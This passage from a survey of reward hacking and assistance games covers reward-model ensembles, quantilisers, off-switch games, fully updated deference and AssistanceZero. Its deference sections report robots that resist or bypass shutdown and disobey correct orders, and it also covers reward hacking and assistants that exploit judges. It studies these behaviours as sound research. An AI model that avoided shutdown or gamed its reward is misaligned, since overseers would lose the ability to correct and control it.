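No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. If every model scores long answers one point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were a point better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer key or a person's judgement.

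*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that, in the favourable case where the ensemble's members are unbiased, the gap between a policy optimised for the ensemble and the best possible policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many members. Models fine-tuned from the same base model tend to share errors, which limits the improvement.

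Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining scores from five reward models, each of which scored 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging the scores selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems. Using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for uncertainty raised this to 10.8%, which is one more problem. The language model that wrote the answers was very weak, and only 3% of its answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result gives no reason to expect much from combining the same scores more cautiously.

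Other recent methods change how a system measures or uses uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when either an ensemble's value estimates or the annotators disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds with simulated annotators. The method assumes that large errors come with high uncertainty, an assumption that fails when all the models and annotators make the same mistake.

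*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble with one model that estimates its own uncertainty, which takes less computing power. The model builds each reward from a few factors, and its prior pushes the rest towards zero. This is meant to remove misleading features such as length, and the method reduced overoptimisation in the paper's experiments. It addresses shared errors more directly than adding ensemble members does, but length could remain as a factor if it helped to predict the annotators' choices.

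Khattar and colleagues found a similar limit with a single scorer. Their rule rejected every action the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining action with the best task score. As the number of proposed actions rose from 5 to 75, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161. The simulator had wrongly classed all of these choices as safe, so a stricter rule based on its predictions could not have caught them.

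### What each rule needs and what it gives up

| Rule | What the engineer must supply | What the robot gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Plausible rewards that include the true one or something more pessimistic, and a reference point | Behaviour that any plausible reward scores badly, however good it is on average |
| Quantiliser | A reference policy that rarely does harm, and a value for q | Behaviour the reference policy never produces, and some of the gain from rare behaviour |
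| χ² penalty | A reference policy, and an estimate of how well the proxy correlates with the true reward under it | Behaviour that leads to states the reference policy rarely visits |
| Uncertainty penalty | Reward models whose errors differ | Good behaviour that the models disagree about |

A quantiliser or a χ² penalty can protect the person from a danger that nobody has thought of. If the cup-carrying robot had no laptop feature, no candidate reward would depend on the laptop, so even a worst-case robot that measured rewards from zero could misjudge a route over it. A quantiliser would still take such routes at most 1/q times as often as people do.

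That protection is most useful where there are good records of safe behaviour, as there may be for insulin doses or motorway driving. No such records exist for a new task, so an engineer may have to rely on a range of plausible rewards and accept that the robot will often do too little. An uncertainty penalty is easier to add to an existing system, but its protection is the hardest to check in advance, because agreement between the reward models is not evidence that they are right.

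All these rules make the robot give up some reward every time it acts under uncertainty. If the person is happy for the robot to carry coffee over the laptop, a robot that plans for the worst case and never learns this will take the slower route on every trip.

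## Letting the robot keep learning what the person wants

So far, the cup-carrying robot has had to pick a route without finding out whether the person minds coffee passing over their laptop. If it can ask first, it doesn't have to choose between risking the laptop and always taking the slower route.

### What a question is worth

Once the person has chosen route B over route A, D is worth 6.92 points on average, and E is worth 9.92 plus the laptop weight. Suppose the robot asks about the laptop and the person answers truthfully.

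| Laptop weight | Best route | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | D | 6.92 |
| 0 | E | 9.92 |
| +10 | E | 19.92 |

The three answers are equally likely, so asking first yields 12.25 points on average, while taking E without asking yields 9.92. Asking therefore gains 2.33 points, and the robot should ask unless the delay and annoyance would be worse for the person than losing those points.

A question has value only if an answer could change what the robot does. Asking about steadiness first would be worth nothing, because E has the highest average reward whether the steadiness weight is 1 or 3. If the person has already said that the laptop weight is −10, the same question is worth 0.54 points, because C beats D when the steadiness weight is 1.

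The spread of the posterior now matters too. If the laptop weights were −1,000, 0 and +1,000, asking about the laptop would be worth 332 points.

Unlike a robot that must act at once, one that can ask takes the argmax over policies that include its response to each answer, such as "ask, then take D if the weight is −10 and E otherwise". For any free and truthful question,

average over answers of (best average reward given the answer) ≥ best average reward without asking.

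Getting an answer from the person cannot lower the robot's average reward, because the robot could always ignore the answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains that the statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this kind of learning part of the robot's task in a model they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now often call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and share one reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the person act.

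In an assistance game, the robot's goal is always to satisfy the person's preferences, and learning changes only its estimate of what those preferences are. When someone makes coffee every morning, the robot gets evidence that they want coffee, but it doesn't start wanting coffee for itself.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person also has a reason to teach. In the office-supplies example, the person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot saw that, it would make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that assumes people always act as if they were alone would misread this choice.

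Finding the best pair of policies is hard because the robot has to plan for every posterior over θ it might later hold, even though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it needs to track only the current state and its current posterior. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to cut the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows θ. The method also drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Teaching still emerged in the larger problems that the method made solvable.

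### The off-switch game

A person who can stop the robot gives it information by deciding whether to do so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot with three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off. If the plan is worth U to the person, and they allow it with probability p(U), then

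gain from waiting = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

A perfectly rational person allows the plan exactly when U is at least zero. Waiting then blocks only harmful plans, so the gain from waiting is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

Neth works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob may book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob considers every value for the booking between −40 and 60 equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob instead believes the value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking shrinks from 8 points to half a point.

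It shrinks further if Alice makes mistakes. The table assumes she gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, however much is at stake.

| Chance that Alice answers wrongly | Gain from asking, value between −40 and 60 | Gain from asking, value between −10 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 5.4 | −3.6 |
| 40% | −2.4 | −15.9 |

The uncertain assistant should ask Alice unless she is wrong more than 31% of the time. The limit is 1.2% for the confident assistant, because Alice's mistakes would mostly block bookings she would have liked.

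Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as noisy rationality assumes. For a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

gain from waiting = σ² × E[slope of p] − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot).

The slope measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow a plan as its value rises. If lightning tripped the switch at random, the slope would be zero and the robot could only do worse by waiting. A toddler alone in a self-driving car would press the switch almost as randomly, so the car should not offer the toddler one.

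Designers cannot fix this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait but made it less valuable to the person, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Reasons not to defer

The person may also know less than the robot. Suppose the cup-carrying robot can see that the laptop is a cardboard model, but the person can't see this and the robot can't tell them. If the person switches the robot off, it learns only that they dislike coffee over real laptops. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information never lowers the reward they can achieve, but it can make the robot defer less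 often. *Human Control* (2023) gives sufficient conditions for a robot in an assistance game to shut down when it should. They include the robot knowing everything the person has observed, and the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown.

Neth also questions whether robots will always value information. Good's theorem assumes that the robot maximises average reward and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may decline to ask, because an answer could mislead it. A robot may also decline if it gives some probability to its own updating going wrong, which is reasonable because exact Bayesian updating is intractable in general. One reply is that engineers should build robots that maximise the average, but Neth answers that many people are sensitive to risk and would want a robot acting for them to be so too. The objection shows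 that deference can fail, but not that such failures are common. When asking is worth 8 points, as in the first hotel example, a small chance of a faulty update would rarely outweigh that benefit.

### When the robot's model is wrong

A more serious problem is that the calculation uses the robot's own prior and its own model of the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence and maximises the reward it infers. With a correct model, the second robot does at least as well on average, and it does better if the person isn't perfectly rational because it disobeys orders that look like mistakes.

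If the model lacks a feature the person cares about, the same reasoning leads the robot to disobey good orders. Suppose the cup-carrying robot's model has no feature for the laptop, and the person orders route D when E is also available. D and E are equally steady, and E is faster, so E scores 3 points more under every reward the robot considers. The robot takes E however often the person orders D, and treats the orders as mistakes.

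In simulations where the person's reward depended on ten features, Milli and colleagues found that robots missing some of those features obeyed too little and could do worse than a fully obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct features alone, but still did better than a fully obedient robot. So a designer who is unsure which features matter should include more of them.

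Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. A robot that ignores its prior and uses the single reward that best explains a person's orders should follow the first order if any reward it considers would make that order the best choice. If it would often have disobeyed first orders, its model is probably missing something. They had the robot obey its first ten orders while it ran this test, then keep obeying if it failed the test. This improved the results when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when they weren't.

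*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes a robot ignore what the person tells it. The robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error and scores the bad outcome as +54, so it takes the risky route whatever the person says. An off switch halfway along doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because shutting down scores 0 and the faulty robot expects more from continuing. The faulty robots lose 50 points in 5% of all cases, which makes the average result negative whatever the person does.

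If engineers wire the switch so that the robot must obey it, the person can always recommend the safe route and switch off any robot that takes the other one, for an average result of 0.9. But a faulty robot will bypass the switch if it can. Carey also considers giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, and fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly.

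This is consistent with the off-switch theorems, which Carey accepts for a robot whose prior and reward contain no errors. But people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. Carey also finds a gap in Milli and colleagues' test. If a robot's software cannot distinguish a good action from a similar bad one, the robot will appear to predict the person's orders perfectly and then perform the bad action. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, but leaves open how to remove every incentive to get around it.

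### Fully updated deference

Even a robot with no bugs has less reason to defer as it learns. The essay *Updated deference* describes this problem, which researchers call fully updated deference. Suppose a robot considers three reward functions equally likely. It would get 10 by maximising the right one and 0 by maximising a wrong one, while people working without it would get 6. Acting now would yield 3.3 on average, so the robot would rather let people switch it off. But if it can stay on and watch people until it knows which reward function is right before acting, it can get close to 10. A capable robot will foresee this and resist being switched off even while it is still uncertain.

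Making people's behaviour uninformative would not solve the problem. The robot accepts shutdown only because it expects people to act in ways that score well on the true reward, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence about that reward. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the robot maximises the average reward over the remaining possibilities, as it would if it had never been able to learn.

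Whether this harms the person depends on what the robot ends up believing. If it has found the true reward, the person gets 10 instead of 6. In *Updated deference is not a strong argument...*, Vendrov points out that the original example gives the true reward a probability of zero, so the failure comes from a wrong prior. Vendrov also warns that competition may favour systems that act effectively over systems with accurate beliefs.

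The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Vendrov's post, largely accepts this but draws a less hopeful conclusion. The argument shows that, at least in the long run, uncertainty won't make a robot correctable if nobody knows how to specify a learning process that ends with the right reward, though some people had hoped it would. Specifying that process is hard because behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what a person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Christiano reports that Russell thinks cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that the current best model of people is always good enough. Christiano finds this plausible mainly as a stopgap, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science.

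### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person and an AI assistant build a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of blocks in a version of the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. Each correct change to the grid earns 1 point and each incorrect change loses 1.

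PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at first. Early in training, the assistant didn't know the plan and mostly placed wrong blocks, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that an assistant trained this way could earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to plan ahead, much as in the chess and Go program AlphaZero, and the network learns from the results. The table shows results from tests on new houses with a simulated person.

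| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| PPO, best version | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

The model used to simulate the person matters because the assistant learns to interpret whatever behaviour that model produces. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models with recordings of five real people. Three of the models show the trade-off.

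| Human model | Error in predicting people building alone (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first model, which approximates noisy rationality, predicted people badly and built much too fast. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors added up and it fell behind. Models that combined imitation with planning seemed to produce the best assistants, including when the researchers tested those assistants with other human models.

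The researchers then tested an AssistanceZero assistant, trained with the combined model, with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant that imitated a human expert's help, and with the expert. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed that it would remove the remaining wrong blocks itself after they broke one or two.

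This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from corrections at a realistic scale. It is weaker evidence about the objections to deference, because every participant saw a single, exact goal on the screen, and the assistant had trained on similar houses. The study didn't test whether an assistant with a wrong prior would let people stop it.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a task hidden from the chatbot, and another, which knew the task, would judge the finished conversation. The chatbot would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and would gain less by fooling the user. However, the judge's score would also be a proxy reward, with errors that the chatbot could learn to exploit.

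### Guarantees for repeated and one-round games

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it finds a good solution. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, provide such a proof for a simpler game. In each round, the person has a preference that only they can see and takes an action, then the assistant sees the action and responds. Both receive the same reward, so they must develop a code in which the person's actions convey what the person wants.

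With ten possible preferences, and ten actions each for the person and the robot, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies, too many to try. The researchers' algorithms run in a reasonable time and, over many rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The average shortfall from that 63% shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/4) after T rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the person and the robot agree on a code in advance, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, and the same reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 63% unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

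The guarantee assumes that the person also follows a particular learning algorithm. Their preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to the assistant, so the guarantee doesn't cover manipulation. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, but a robot that has to infer the true reward can't see it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, ask when a single action is enough for a robot to determine what a person wants. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. For shape 1, the person's only good move is to place the next block at the side. For shape 2, the side and the top are equally good. Suppose the robot initially gives shape 1 a 20% chance and assumes the person acts as if alone. After seeing a block placed at the side, it raises that chance to only 33%, so it completes shape 2.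 A person who wants shape 1 cannot prevent this with any choice of move.

The robot can instead expect people to choose actions for what they communicate. Someone who wanted shape 2 would do better to place the block on top, which rules out shape 1. The robot can therefore conclude that a block at the side means shape 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game when each goal has an action that distinguishes it in this way.

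The method depends on the person thinking about how the robot will interpret their actions. If they don't, a block at the side still means only a 33% chance of shape 1, but the robot is certain of it, so it will be wrong two times in three. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot still responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. That helps people who know how the robot interprets their actions, but could easily confuse a new user.

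### Repairing a reward with feedback

Engineers often have a written reward that is mostly right. Inverse reward design treats this reward as evidence about what its author wants. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead adds a learned correction to the written reward. In each round, the robot trains on the current corrected reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The method then adjusts the correction to fit all the comparisons so far.

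A comparison that contradicts the written reward doesn't show whether the better behaviour scored too low or the worse one too high. The method favours the explanation that the worse one scored too high, since most known cases of reward hacking involve behaviour that scores too high. Where the written reward already matches the person's judgement, the method keeps the correction close to zero. It weakens both biases over time, in case the written reward has other kinds of errors.

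The paper proves that if the robot's policy stays the same from one round to the next, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The person has already compared the two, and if they had preferred the reference behaviour, the corrected reward would have ranked it higher and the robot would have changed its policy.

The proof depends on strong assumptions about the feedback. The person must compare every trajectory the robot might produce with every one the reference policy might produce, without error, and judge them by regret, meaning how far each trajectory's actions fall short of the best ones. The corrected reward must also fit all these judgements, and the robot must find the best policy for that reward.

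The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering simulators from the χ² penalty tests, with simulated judgements that included some random mistakes. The repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference policy in all four simulators. They also matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and usually needed fewer comparisons. The method remained competitive even when the reference policy was random. These results are more encouraging than those from the earlier attempt to use fresh comparisons to correct a learned reward for simulated feeding, perhaps because the reference policy gave the person something useful to compare with the robot's mistakes.

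Real people might find the comparisons difficult because each one covers a complete trajectory, which in the glucose simulator means 5,760 steps of insulin treatment. In that simulator, the results eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward went on for longer than it had during the repair process.
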